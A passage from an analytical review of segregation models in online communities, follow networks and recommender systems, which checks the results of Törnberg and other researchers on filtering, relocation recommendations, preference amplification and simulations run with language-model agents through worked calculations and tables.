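In an evenly split community, this probability is 11/1,024, or about 0.011. But because users draw ten new contacts at every step, about 42% of them would leave at least once in 50 steps, even if every community stayed evenly split. A resident of the checkerboard, by contrast, keeps the same eight neighbours until somebody moves.

Once a community is uneven, the two groups leave at very different rates:

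| Split | Chance that a minority member leaves on their turn | Chance that a majority member leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 50:50 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| 60:40 | 0.046 | 0.0017 |
| 70:30 | 0.15 | 0.00014 |
| 80:20 | 0.38 | 0.000004 |

In a community split 60:40, each minority member is about 28 times as likely to leave as each majority member. A random start will put about one of the 20 communities at 60:40 or beyond. A 60:40 community of 100 members loses about 1.9 minority members and 0.1 majority members per step. The newcomers who replace them come from both groups about equally, so the majority's lead grows from 20 to almost 22 in one step, and the larger the lead gets, the faster the remaining minority members leave.

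Random arrivals slow the separation because they bring minority members back. If users who left a community quit the platform, the communities would become uniform sooner. In this model, therefore, people can separate just by leaving their communities, even if they don't find better ones.

### What the tipping point depends on

Törnberg contrasts the tipping point of about 0.1 with one of about 0.3 on the checkerboard and concludes that online communities are much more prone to separation. The comparison supports that conclusion less than it seems to, because a user with θ = 0.1 leaves when exactly one contact in ten is similar. They need two in ten to stay, so their threshold in Schelling's sense is 20%.

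The sudden change at 0.1 also comes from the sample of ten. As in any small neighbourhood, only a few thresholds differ in practice, and every θ from 0.1 to just below 0.2 gives the same rule. Below 0.1, users leave only if all ten contacts disagree with them, which has a probability of about 0.001 in an evenly split community. At 0.1, they also leave if exactly one contact agrees, and the probability of leaving rises to 0.011. With the same θ and 20 contacts, it would be only 0.0002, and with 100 contacts it would be so small that no user would ever leave. For 1% of users to leave per turn with 100 contacts, θ would have to be about 0.38.

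The length of the run also matters. When users leave only if all ten contacts disagree, a minority member of a 60:40 community is 58 times as likely to leave as a majority member. This feedback widens the majority's lead of 20 by only about a quarter of a person per step, compared with almost two at θ = 0.1. Fifty steps are too few for it to separate people, but several hundred might be enough. Törnberg acknowledges that the runs need not reach equilibrium and that 50 steps require an exit chance of around 1%.

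The figure of 0.1 therefore applies to a model with ten contacts and 50 steps, and there is no reason to expect a real forum to tip at the same value. The more useful finding is that tolerant people can separate if they repeatedly judge a community by a small sample of it. Online, software often chooses that sample, and Törnberg also ran a version of the model in which the software favours similar people.

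Users who leave when they are almost alone in their opinion are acting on a preference, though a very mild one. The title of the 2025 version denied that homophily preferences were necessary, although in the text Törnberg attributed the decision to move to "a weak homophily preference". The 2026 title accurately rules out only a preference for homogeneity, since no user in the model looks for similar people and everyone is content in an even mixture unless they have an unlucky draw. But users always leave when all their contacts disagree with them and never leave when all of them agree, which is the same asymmetry that Zhang's theorem requires. The model therefore shows, as Schelling's did, that a very mild preference can produce separation. Users may also have a reason to leave other than wanting similar company, such as nine in ten of their contacts constantly arguing with them.

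Törnberg defines separation as the probability that two people who meet in a community share an opinion, and mistakenly describes 0 as full mixing. With two groups of equal size, full mixing gives 0.5, because half of all meetings are between people who share an opinion. A 60:40 community scores 0.52, which is slight separation but looks strong on a scale that starts at 0. The finding of nearly complete separation stands, because a score of 1 means complete separation whether the scale starts at 0 or 0.5.

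### When random moves mix people again

Cao and Cortez (2026), in *Relocation without preference*, also send movers to random places, yet in some of their cases a separated city becomes mixed again. Their city consists of neighbourhoods with equal numbers of houses, some of them vacant. Families have no threshold. Each family moves to a random vacant house at a rate proportional to

β + λ × (number of families of the other type in the neighbourhood).

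Here β stands for moves that have nothing to do with the neighbours, and λ for intolerance. In very large neighbourhoods, the fraction of houses occupied by the other type takes the place of the number. Cao and Cortez studied two extreme cases, one with countless neighbourhoods of two houses each and the other with a fixed number of enormous neighbourhoods. With λ above zero, they found the following:

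| Neighbourhoods | Background movement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Two houses | None (β = 0) | Mixed neighbourhoods disappear (proved) |
| Very large | None (β = 0) | Each neighbourhood keeps its initial surplus of one group for ever (proved) |
| Very large | Some (β > 0), groups of equal size | Every neighbourhood ends up with the same mix, from any start (proved) |
| Very large | Some (β > 0), groups of unequal size | The even mix recovers from small disturbances (proved) and, in simulations of three neighbourhoods, from larger ones |

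When each neighbourhood has two houses, families have a reason to move only if their neighbour is of a different type, so they keep moving until no mixed pair is left. The share of mixed neighbourhoods falls at least as fast as *e*^(−*v*λ*t*), where *v* is the share of vacant houses and *t* is time. If families also move for other reasons, some will form new mixed pairs, so mixed neighbourhoods never vanish completely.

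The rules for leaving explain why the results for large neighbourhoods seem to conflict with Törnberg's. In a neighbourhood with 60 red and 40 blue families, each blue family has one and a half times as many neighbours of the other type as each red family, and is one and a half times as likely to leave because of them. But there are also one and a half times as many red families, so equal numbers of each type leave and the red lead stays at 20, however intolerant people are. Background movement then removes more red families than blue ones, because there are more of them, and the lead shrinks.

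In Törnberg's 60:40 community, a minority member is 28 times as likely to leave as a majority member, which far outweighs the difference in numbers. So when people move to random destinations, communities can either separate or stay mixed. They separate if people's chance of leaving rises more than in proportion to the share of different people around them, and by enough to outweigh moves made for unrelated reasons. In Törnberg's community of 100, with ten contacts and θ = 0.1, those unrelated moves would have to remove almost 9% of members at every step to cancel the growth of a 60:40 majority. That is about eight times the rate at which people leave an evenly split community because of disagreement.

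People leave online groups for many reasons unrelated to the other members, such as a new job or a lost interest. These moves work against separation only if people choose their next groups more or less at random. If they follow their friends instead, the moves may not mix the groups.

### Dropping a follow link

In 2025, Törnberg argued that networks such as X and Bluesky are unlikely to make people more separated than they want to be. When someone leaves a group, the group changes for everyone in it, but unfollowing someone doesn't make anybody else more likely to be dissatisfied. Even if a red user ends a mutual friendship with a blue user, the blue user's share of blue friends rises. Both users are then closer to being content, so neither has a new reason to drop anyone else.

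The simulations in *Schelling segregation dynamics in densely-connected social network graphs* support this argument. Each of 1,000 people started with 80 random ties and wanted at least a certain share of their contacts to be similar to them. Anyone below that threshold dropped ties to the other group one at a time, and got a random new tie only if they had fewer than 40 left. With equal groups and thresholds between 50% and 95%, people ended up only about two percentage points above their threshold, so those who wanted 60% similar contacts got 62%. Dropping one tie in 80 barely changes the mix, so people could stop almost exactly where they wanted to. At thresholds of 30% or less, nobody changed any ties.

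The outcome can be different when people have few ties. The same paper describes a 2018 study by Gretha and colleagues, in which 1,000 people began with four ties each and wanted half of their contacts to be similar. They became more separated than they wanted, and when they chose new contacts at random, dissatisfaction spread through the network in waves. This is probably because a new mutual tie also changes the mix of contacts for the person at the other end. If that person has only four contacts, a single unwelcome one can push them below their threshold. Following on X is one-way, so a new follower doesn't change whom the other person follows. Törnberg's argument is therefore strongest for one-way links and for people with many contacts.

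Henry, Prałat and Zhang (2011) seem to contradict it in *Emergence of segregation in evolving social networks*, where they prove that even the weakest aversion to people who are different separates a network. At each step, their model picks one tie at random. The two people cut it with probability *d* × *p*, where *d* is how different they are, on a scale up to 1, and *p* is the strength of the aversion. If they do, one of them gets a new contact, chosen at random from the whole network.

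Suppose there are four degrees of difference, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, and ties are at first split equally among them. In the long run, the shares become 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. New ties are equally likely to have any degree of difference, but ties between the most different people end four times as fast as ties between the most similar, so eventually there are a quarter as many of them. A weaker aversion slows this process but doesn't change the long-run shares, because it reduces the rate at which every tie ends by the same proportion.

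Both claims can be true because Törnberg's is about cascades, and the model of Henry and colleagues has none. In that model, two people judge their tie without regard to any other, and cutting it gives nobody else a reason to cut one. Ties between dissimilar people don't last as long, so over time fewer of them are left. The network does separate, but this isn't a Schelling effect because no move triggers another. In the 2026 version, Törnberg accepts that networks can separate gradually, but the explanation there includes people choosing similar contacts, which nobody does in Henry and colleagues' model.

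The claim that any aversion, however slight, is enough to separate people depends on the model's assumption that ties end only because of aversion. Suppose instead that 10% of all ties end each month for unrelated reasons, and that aversion raises the rate to 11% for ties between two equally large groups. If new ties are random, about 52% of ties will eventually be within groups, which is hardly separation. Aversion has to be a large part of why people lose touch, just as intolerance has to outweigh background movement when people leave communities.

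A network can also have mostly ties between similar people without splitting into camps. Henry and colleagues point out that if a trait varies evenly across the population, everyone will tend to have contacts like themselves, but the network will have no natural place to divide. It divides if people's traits fall into two clusters, as in their simulation of 100 people with 300 ties.

They also assumed that people's traits are fixed. This is reasonable for race but less so for opinions, which contact with other people can change. *Homophily, influence and the decay of segregation in self-organizing networks* (2016) adds social influence to a model of this kind and proves that, in large networks, even a tiny amount overcomes the tendency to separate. Törnberg's users never change their minds either, so adding social influence could also weaken separation between communities, although the proof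 doesn't cover Törnberg's model.

People often befriend friends of friends. According to *Network inequality through preferential attachment, triadic closure, and homophily*, these ties weaken strong separation if people choose among their friends' friends without regard to group. If people favour their own group in that choice too, the ties make no difference to a network already separated by such preferences. Henry and colleagues had expected these ties to make real networks more separated than their model, because friends of friends tend to be similar.

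### Chain reactions and first choices

Unfollowing can also be part of a chain reaction in which nobody responds to the mix of people around them. *Polarized information ecosystems can reorganize social networks via information cascades* (Tokita, Guess and Tarnita, 2021) models people who don't know one another's politics. Each trusts one of two news sources, but most hear about a story from their contacts and react if enough of those contacts have reacted. Afterwards, one person who reacted checks their own source. If the story wasn't important enough there to justify a reaction, they drop a random contact who also reacted. A new tie then forms between two random people who weren't connected. The network became sorted by politics unless the two sources almost always agreed on how important a story was.

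Tokita and colleagues compared this prediction with data on 4,000 Twitter users over six weeks in 2020. Liberal users who followed Vox and conservative users who followed the Washington Examiner lost followers of the opposite ideology more often than they would have if unfollowing had been random. Users who followed CBS News or USA Today, whose coverage was more alike, showed no clear excess of such losses. This fits the model, but the difference between the two pairs of outlets narrowly missed conventional statistical significance (*p* = 0.06), and the data don't show why anyone unfollowed.

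A follow network can even separate without anyone leaving. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) simulated a platform with 500 users, each played by a language model with a profile based on a respondent to an American election survey. Users could post, repost and follow others. After 10,000 steps, about 92% of ties were within a party, which corresponds to an average E–I index of −0.84. The index is the number of ties between parties minus the number within them, divided by the total. Showing posts from unfollowed accounts in chronological order, instead of favouring popular posts, did not reduce the separation.

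The language model chose whom to follow after reading biographies and posts, so the result depends on how well its choices match those of real people. But it shows that a study of departures alone can miss separation, because these users had mostly followed their own side from the start.

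## Adding a recommender to the model

Researchers have added recommenders to these models at several points, to change whom people come across in their community, where they go when they leave it, which accounts they follow, or what they prefer. Showing people more of what resembles them increases separation at some of these points and reduces it at others.

### Filtering what people see

In the model of online communities, users meet ten random members of their community and, at θ = 0.1, leave if at most one of the ten shares their opinion. Törnberg added a filter that picks a fixed share *b* of the ten from members who agree with the user, while the rest are still random. The filter doesn't change who belongs to which community. It represents personalised ranking on sites such as Reddit, where a user's past behaviour influences which of a community's posts they see.

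With a recommender in the model, we can measure two kinds of separation. Structural separation concerns who belongs to each community, and perceived separation concerns whom users come across, including the contacts the filter picks for them. In Törnberg's simulations, both fell sharply as the filter became stronger, although one might expect a filter to increase at least perceived separation.

The reason is that users who see a few people like themselves don't leave. This table gives the chance that a user leaves on their turn, with ten contacts and θ = 0.1:

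| Contacts picked by the software | Any member, 50:50 split | Minority member, 60:40 split | Minority member, 80:20 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| One who disagrees | 0.020 | 0.071 | 0.44 |
| None | 0.011 | 0.046 | 0.38 |
| One who agrees | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.13 |
| Two who agree | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If one similar contact is guaranteed, a user in an evenly split community leaves only if the other nine contacts all disagree with them, which has a probability of (1/2)^9, or about 0.002. If two are guaranteed, no user ever has few enough similar contacts to leave. Every community then keeps the mix it started with, but the filter can't create a mixture where there wasn't one.

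A single guaranteed contact only slows the process. In a 60:40 community of 100 members, the majority's lead grows by about 0.4 people per step instead of almost two. Minority members are still 38 times as likely to leave as majority members, so a run much longer than 50 steps could end in strong separation anyway.

The filter also has to be stronger if users are less tolerant. At θ = 0.3, users leave an evenly split community 17% of the time without a filter and 9% of the time with one guaranteed contact, which is still far more than enough to start a cascade. It would take four guaranteed contacts to ensure that no one leaves.

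Perceived separation falls only up to a point. If a share *S* of random encounters in a community are between people who agree, then with the filter the share is

*b* + (1 − *b*)*S*.

In a completely separated community, *S* is 1 and users meet nobody who disagrees. In an evenly mixed one with two guaranteed contacts, 60% of encounters are with people who agree and 40% are with people who disagree. Once nobody is leaving, a stronger filter has no further benefit and only raises the share of encounters with people who agree, to 75% with five guaranteed contacts and 100% with ten. With ten, the two groups would never meet, even though the community's membership was evenly mixed.

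Törnberg also warns that software promoting contact with opposing views could speed up separation by making more people leave. The paper doesn't simulate this, but in the first row of the table, replacing one random contact with somebody who disagrees nearly doubles the chance of leaving an evenly split community.

Törnberg cites another kind of model, by Pansanella and colleagues (2022), in which people in a network replace their ties. Filtering slows separation there by sparing people disagreeable encounters. In other models, filtering reinforces separation. The result for communities depends on two simplifications in particular. People who leave a community still move to a random one, so the software doesn't influence where they go. Opinions and thresholds also stay fixed, however long a user spends among people who agree with them.

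### Suggesting where to go next

When destinations are random, as they are for Cao and Cortez too, separation can come only from differences in how quickly people leave. In Schelling's own model, people who move look for a suitable place. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (2025) compares versions of the model in which discontented people inspect a limited number of vacant places and stay where they are if none is acceptable. Of the rules it varies, the search method and the standard for accepting a place had the strongest effects on the outcome, and a recommender can change both.

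Mauro and Pappalardo (2024), in *The Role of Relocation Policies in Urban Segregation Dynamics*, added a recommender based on property websites to Schelling's model. Their board has 2,500 squares, three-quarters of them occupied, and 60% of the people belong to one group. As in one of Schelling's variations, everyone wants at least three similar neighbours and doesn't care who else is there. Without the recommender, a discontented person moves to a random vacant square, whether or not it is suitable. With it, the 600 or so vacant squares are ranked, and the person picks at random from the top 30, about as many as a property website shows on one page.

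Two of the rankings list only squares where the person would be content. "Maximum improvement" puts the squares with the most similar neighbours first, while "minimum improvement" starts with those that have just enough similar neighbours to content the person. Mauro and Pappalardo ran each version 100 times and measured the average share of the eight surrounding squares that held similar people. Vacant squares lower this score, so a random arrangement scores only about 0.39.

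| How people choose a new place | Final score | Change from random moves |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.66 | |
| Maximum improvement | about 0.75 | +13.64% |
| Minimum improvement | about 0.55 | −16.67% |

These figures are for boards where everyone uses the recommender, but minimum improvement reduced separation substantially even when only a few people did. Both rankings also helped people settle sooner than moving at random. Random movers needed about 27 steps before everyone was content, because they often landed somewhere unsuitable and had to move again.

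People in this model are as happy with three similar neighbours as with eight, so the additional separation under maximum improvement satisfies nobody's preferences. It arises because the ranking treats more similarity as a better match, when people only wanted enough of it. Real users may prefer more similarity, but software that learns only from their choices could have trouble distinguishing people who want more from people who want enough. Accurate recommendations can also increase separation. Weng, Mauro and colleagues simulated restaurant recommendations in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (2026) and found that the most accurate algorithm left people 15–21% more segregated by income than they actually are.

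Mauro and Pappalardo also tried other rankings. Favouring squares that were nearby and close to the centre reduced separation but made people take longer to settle. Most surprisingly, sending people to neighbourhoods with a different average income increased separation, while sending them to similar ones reduced it. However, the printed formula for the similarity of two neighbourhoods gives higher values the more their incomes differ. If the program used that formula as printed, the "different" and "similar" labels on these results are swapped.

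Their board has no online groups, but the community model illustrates how steering could affect them. In the 60:40 community of 100 members, at θ = 0.1 and without a filter, the majority's lead grows by almost two people per step when newcomers arrive at random. If the software suggests communities by similarity and 80% of newcomers share the majority's opinion, the lead grows by almost three people per step.

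If the software instead tried to restore the balance, about 95% of newcomers would have to hold the minority opinion just to stop the majority's lead from growing, because about 95% of the people leaving hold it. These newcomers would then be as likely to leave as the people they replaced. Steering people towards mixed communities does little good if they don't stay, so in this model it would work better with a filter that gives them some like-minded company when they arrive.

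### Recommending accounts and posts

On a network such as X, recommendations can change whom people follow. Earlier models give conflicting results about the effect. *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) cites studies in which suggesting friends of friends increased fragmentation and polarisation. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) cites a model by Wang and colleagues in which added links reduced conflict between opinions. One difficulty is that polarisation, meaning that opinions in the whole population have split into camps, differs from separation. People with opposite views can still follow one another, and people can follow only those like themselves even when the population covers the full range of views.

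Zhao and colleagues built a model that keeps the two apart and asks which comes first. It has 500 users, who each follow about 15 random others at the start. Opinions lie on a scale from −1 to 1. At each step:

1. Users see the latest posts from the accounts they follow and ten recommended posts. They find a post agreeable if its opinion is within 0.45 of their own.
2. They move their opinion a fraction α of the way towards the average of the agreeable posts.
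3. With probability *q*, they unfollow one account whose post they didn't find agreeable, and instead follow the author of an agreeable recommended post.
4. With probability *p*, they repost something agreeable. Otherwise they post their own opinion.

The recommender can choose posts at random, by links, or by content. The link-based method picks recent posts by people who share many contacts with the user. The content-based method picks the posts closest to the user's own opinion.

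Whether opinions split before the network does depends first of all on how quickly people change their minds. With random recommendations and *q* at 0.025, opinions split first when α was 0.05. When α was 0.005, people moved towards others' opinions so slowly that they had replaced many of their links before opinions split. The network can therefore separate first without personalisation.

This isn't surprising, because under the third rule users always replace a disagreeable account with an agreeable one, and they hardly need help to find someone similar to follow. At the start, a user in the middle of the scale finds about 45% of random posts agreeable, so a random selection of ten includes at least one agreeable post more than 99% of the time.

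When α and *q* were about equal, recommendations based on content made the network more likely to separate before opinions did. In some cases where people changed their opinions much faster than their links, the recommendations had the opposite effect. The paper's title and summary emphasise the first result, but it holds only for part of the range that Zhao and colleagues explored in 1,024 scenarios.

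In the runs where separation came first, users also replaced their links 32% earlier with content-based recommendations, on a scale adjusted for the length of each run. Zhao and colleagues measured how closed the resulting groups were by counting triangles in which one user follows two others, one of whom follows the other. With content-based recommendations, there were 123% more of these triangles when separation came first than when polarisation did, compared with 17% more with link-based recommendations. When separation came first, content-based recommendations led to only 7% more triangles than link-based ones. That is still notable, because the link-based recommender creates triangles directly by suggesting people with shared contacts, while the content-based one only matches opinions.

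Reposting had a larger effect on the final outcome. Runs in which separation came first almost always finished in consensus without reposting, but a substantial share ended with two or more camps when users could repost. Zhao and colleagues explain that reposts carry slightly different opinions into groups that had nearly settled, and users whose opinions change slowly get stuck in separate clusters instead of drifting together.

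The runs that end in consensus also show a problem with the word "segregation" in the paper's title. The index behind it measures the share of follow links between people whose opinions are within 0.45 of each other, adjusted for the share expected by chance at the start. It reaches its maximum both when two camps ignore each other and when everyone agrees. A high value early in a run that ends in consensus may therefore mean only that people are following others they will soon agree with, without anyone being cut off.

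Changing opinions also allow chain reactions that wouldn't otherwise occur in a network of one-way links. When a user in this model follows a new account, that account gradually changes the user's opinion, and so changes the posts that the user's followers see. Some followers may then disagree with those posts and unfollow the user. The study doesn't measure how often this happens, so it doesn't establish a Schelling effect.

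### Changing what people want

A system can also drive people apart without changing anyone's surroundings. In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) analysed a loop between one user and one recommender, with no other users in the model. As the user sees more of something, they come to like it more. The system registers the stronger response and shows them still more of it.

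The recommender describes each item by a list of numbers, *x*, that measure features such as how violent or funny a video is. A second list, *u*, estimates how much the user values each feature. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the item's score, *s*. The predicted probability that the user will like the item is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)), which is above one half when *s* is positive. The recommender picks items to show at random, with probabilities proportional to *e*^(β*s*), so items with higher scores are more likely to appear. When β is large, it shows almost only the top-scoring items. After each response, it adjusts *u* to improve its predictions.

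Kalimeris and colleagues make the crucial assumption that users like items with positive scores slightly more than the system predicts, and items with negative scores slightly less. This effect is strongest for moderate scores and fades when people already have firm views.

Suppose the system expects a user of medium sensitivity to like a type of video 62% of the time. According to the formula, the user actually likes it 79% of the time. If the system corrected its prediction to 79%, the user's rate would rise to 85%. For another user, whom the system expects to like the same videos 38% of the time, the rate would fall to 21% and then 15%. The gap between the two users would grow from 24 percentage points to 70, even though they have never encountered each other.

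Kalimeris and colleagues proved that this process never stabilizes. If the items vary enough in their features and *u* doesn't start at zero, *u* gets longer at every step. If the features are also uncorrelated, each score moves further from zero and keeps its sign, so likes and dislikes both become more extreme. The proof doesn't establish how fast this happens.

In simulations with 100,000 artificial items and with real ratings of films and songs, predicted probabilities moved towards 0 or 1. Recommendations narrowed faster when β was larger or users were more sensitive. Even when only 0.1% of items were of a problematic type, users who initially leaned towards them saw them more and more often, because similar but acceptable items led the system in that direction.

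The theorem describes what happens if people drift, but it isn't evidence that they do. The assumption of drift is also unusual because it makes a user's taste depend on the system's current score rather than on what they have seen. Users' opinions therefore drift even about items the system has never shown them. And because their response always goes further than the prediction, the prediction can match it only at zero.

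The paper's experiment on Facebook's video recommendations tested a remedy. The researchers picked users for whom borderline nudity, which broke no rules, made up more than a quarter of the videos they saw in a week. For 37,000 of these users, they cut the scores of such videos to a tenth, while another 37,000 saw the usual ranking. Over three weeks, the treated users saw fewer and fewer of these videos, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. This suggests that the system had been showing people more of this material than they wanted, which is a different problem from changing what they want.

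Belkin and Madsen (2025), in *Recommender Systems Issue Polarization in Social Networks*, simulated users who revise their beliefs more carefully, by the rules of probability. Personalised recommendations still increased polarisation slightly, and giving users a taste for novelty had no significant effect on it.

Törnberg's model holds users' tolerance fixed, but if filtering made users less tolerant, its benefit could disappear. Suppose a filter guarantees two similar contacts in ten, and users get so used to agreement that θ rises from 0.1 to 0.3. They now leave an evenly split community if at most one of the other eight contacts agrees with them, which happens 3.5% of the time. That is more than three times the rate without a filter at the original θ. If θ rose only to 0.2, the rate would be 0.4% and the filter would still help. This is only an illustration, but it shows that whether filtering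 reduces or increases departures can depend on changes in preferences, which a model with fixed preferences leaves out.

### Users played by language models

Some recent simulations use a language model to choose what each user does, so researchers don't have to write rules for how people respond to one another. Larooij and Törnberg simulated 500 Americans this way, found that they mostly followed users from their own party, and tested six changes to the platform. Each user's timeline had five posts from accounts they followed and five from other accounts, which the basic version chose by popularity. Larooij and Törnberg say that separation arose without recommendation algorithms, but the basic platform did have a simple one. Stronger evidence for their claim is that separation remained when the five posts from other accounts appeared in chronological order.

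Four of the changes affected how the platform chose those five posts:

- showing them in chronological order;
- favouring posts with few reposts;
- favouring posts from the other party;
- favouring posts that scored high on empathy and reasoning, known as "bridging".

Of the other two, one hid users' follower and repost counts, and the other hid their biographies. Only bridging noticeably reduced separation, and the effect was small. The average E–I index went from −0.84 to −0.74, so the share of ties within a party fell from 92% to 87%. Even this effect is uncertain, because each average comes from five runs, and one run of the basic version also had an index of −0.74.

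Showing people more posts from the other party made little difference. They mostly ignored the additional posts and kept engaging with their own side. Nobody in this simulation could leave or unfollow in response to an unwelcome post, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the warning that such exposure could drive people apart.

With posts in chronological order, the most popular account had 56 followers on average instead of 203, because posts no longer gained visibility from already being popular. The link between having extreme views and having many followers also became stronger.

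Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues directly compared recommended links with recommended posts. Their network has 100 users with about five contacts each, and a language model simulates them all in a discussion about remote work. At each of 200 steps, one user writes a post, and everyone who receives it chooses a new position from eleven levels between strongly against and strongly in favour. In one version, the software adds 200 links to the network at the start. In the other, it leaves the network unchanged but shows each post to four additional people. In both versions, the software selects people either by how many contacts they share or by a mix of closeness in the network and similarity of opinion.

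Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues measured the spread of opinions as the variance on a scale from −1 to 1. Without recommendations, it ended at 0.64. Recommendations raised it by between 0.05 and 0.12. Added links based on shared contacts had the smallest effect, and additional posts based partly on opinion had the largest. Part of the increase occurred because people saw more posts. When the researchers stopped each run after the same number of views, the spread was between 0.68 and 0.72. Very large numbers of recommendations sometimes produced less polarisation than moderate numbers, perhaps because they exposed people to a wider range of views.

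Recommending links and recommending posts had similar effects. This makes sense because nobody in the simulation ever drops a contact, so adding a link does little more than ensure that a person keeps receiving someone's posts. The study didn't measure whether people ended up connected to those who agreed with them, so it can't show whether the recommender separated people.

A bigger question for both studies is whether language models respond as people would. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues checked how three models changed their opinions and found habits that could affect the results:

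- After reading a more moderate post from their own side, the simulated users became more extreme in 18–23% of cases.
- After a post from the opposite side, they moved further towards their own side in 27–40% of cases.
- One model drifted slightly towards the negative end of the scale, and another towards the positive end.

If a model tends to answer disagreement with a more extreme opinion, any recommender that increases the number of posts people see could appear to polarise them. The researchers repeated the experiment with different models and topics, and the effect was usually in the same direction. The result is therefore less likely to come from a peculiarity of one model, but it could still come from a tendency they all share. Larooij and Törnberg also got similar patterns from three models, but they describe their findings as a starting point because the models may be biased and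 are hard to check against real behaviour.

Some evidence supports the method. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), whose contributors include researchers at Meta, reports a simulation with 13,835 users who saw real posts from X. It tested three ways of getting people to engage with verified news, and moving news higher in the feed worked best. For one of the three, adding news posts to the feed, the researchers could compare their results with an experiment on people. The effects went in the same direction and were of similar size relative to the amount of news added. But separation depends on people leaving communities and choosing whom to follow, which are more complex decisions than reacting to a news post.

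## Comparing the model's agents with how software works

In the models described so far, people do the moving, and the software only influences what they see or where they go. But on many platforms the ranking program does much of the sorting itself. Such a program is very different from a resident of Schelling's checkerboard, and eight of his assumptions about people may not hold for it. The table pairs each assumption with a fact about a system that would show whether the difference matters.

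| What Schelling's model assumes | What to find out about a system |
|---|---|
| People have thresholds | Whether users leave or click less when the people around them change but the content doesn't |
| Groups are fixed and visible | Whether an outsider could predict the trait from users' recommendations |
| People see only their surroundings | Whether the operator uses its data on everyone to influence the mix, or only to predict reactions |
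| Everyone decides separately | Whether one model serves both groups, and whether its mistakes push similar users the same way |
| A person is in one place | Whether most of a user's communities have the same majority |
| Places are scarce | Whether admitting one user can keep another out |
| Moves are occasional and costly | Whether one user's behaviour quickly changes the rankings that others get |
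| Preferences are fixed | Whether users who get a different ranking at random come to want different things |

### Sorting without group labels

In Schelling's model, a threshold represents an agent's preference about its neighbours. A recommender is instead built around an objective such as predicting clicks, which usually doesn't take into account the mix of people around a user. This weakens the Schelling effect, because the objective doesn't call for moving one person when another arrives or leaves. The recommender can still separate people in a different way.

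Schelling assumed that everyone belongs permanently to one of two groups and that others can recognise which. Recommenders don't need groups. Many use collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from what other users have chosen. Weng and colleagues tested two simple forms in their restaurant simulation. The user-based form finds the people whose past choices are most similar to the user's and suggests what they chose. The item-based form suggests items similar to those the user already chose, and counts two items as similar if the same people chose both. Neither form requires information about what the items are about or who the users are.

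In a small example, a platform has seven discussion groups, and six users have each joined three of them. Three of the users are in their twenties and three are in their sixties, but the platform has never asked for anyone's age.

| User | Age (not in the data) | Groups joined | First suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Twenties | Cooking, gaming, anime | Skateboarding |
| B | Twenties | Cooking, gaming, skateboarding | Anime |
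| C | Twenties | Cooking, anime, skateboarding | Gaming |
| D | Sixties | Cooking, gardening, birdwatching | Antiques |
| E | Sixties | Cooking, gardening, antiques | Birdwatching |
| F | Sixties | Cooking, birdwatching, antiques | Gardening |

The suggestion for A comes from three steps:

1. Count the groups that A shares with each other user. A shares two with B, two with C, and only cooking with D, E and F.
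2. For each group A hasn't joined, add up these counts for its members. Skateboarding has B and C, so it scores 2 + 2 = 4. Gardening has D and E, so it scores 1 + 1 = 2. Birdwatching and antiques also score 2.
3. Suggest the group with the highest score, which is skateboarding.

The same steps produce the rest of the last column. Every young user gets a group with only young members, and every older user gets one with only older members.

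Suppose that everyone accepts, and that two users meet once in each group they share. Before the suggestions, 12 of 21 meetings, or 57%, were between people of similar age. Afterwards it is 24 of 33, or 73%. If all pairs met equally often, it would be 40%. (On a second run, the program would have to suggest groups from the other side because it has no others left, but a large platform rarely runs out.)

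If C were 65, all six suggestions would be the same. The program bases its suggestions on people's tastes, so it separates people by age only to the extent that their tastes differ by age.

Larger systems often use matrix factorisation, the method that Kalimeris and colleagues analysed. It describes each user and item with a list of numbers, and adjusts those numbers until the resulting scores match the recorded choices as closely as possible. With two numbers per user, the closest fit to the table above gives A, B and C the same pair and D, E and F a different pair. The pairs encode the users' age group, although nobody put age into the data.

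How much recommendations reveal about people varies. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) reports on attempts to infer personal traits from what a system recommended. In a well-known set of film ratings, the best method identified users' gender 76% of the time and their age band, out of seven, 47% of the time. About 72% of the users in the full data set are men, so always guessing "male" would do nearly as well. The age result is more informative, since always guessing the most common band would be right only about 35% of the time.

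### Why a correlated variable is enough

The example shows sorting by a correlated variable, like that of Schelling's Baptists and Methodists, who worship separately without having chosen to separate by colour. It isn't a Schelling effect, because it needs no cascade. Nobody left a group or reacted to anyone's age, and A would have got the same suggestion if the other five had ignored theirs.

The difference has a measurable consequence. Suppose a recommender completely separates two equally large clusters of taste, and a share *c* of each cluster belongs to the age group typical of it. The share of meetings between people of the same age group is then

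*c*² + (1 − *c*)².

If *c* is 80%, this comes to 68%, compared with 50% under random mixing. Sorting by taste alone can't separate the age groups any further. If people of different ages with the same tastes still end up apart, something other than taste must be separating them, and it could be a Schelling effect.

The limit rises if the system has more data. If each of 25 independent habits matches a person's age group 60% of the time, the majority of them will match it about 85% of the time. Real habits overlap, so 25 of them contain less information than that. Still, a trait that slightly influences many choices can become one of the main ways a recommender divides people.

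But collaborative filtering doesn't always separate people. None of the algorithms that Weng and colleagues compared used people's incomes, but all of them could affect whom people met at restaurants. The figures below are for Boston, on a scale from 0, for someone who spends equal time around all four income groups, to 1, for someone who meets only one group.

| What the algorithm uses to rank restaurants | Income segregation |
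|---|---|
| The person's own most frequent visits | 0.353 |
| Restaurants with the same visitors (item-based) | 0.283 |
| Visits by similar people (user-based) | 0.225 |
| Where everyone tends to go next | 0.182 |
| Nothing (random choice within reach) | 0.163 |
| No recommender (actual visits) | 0.291 |

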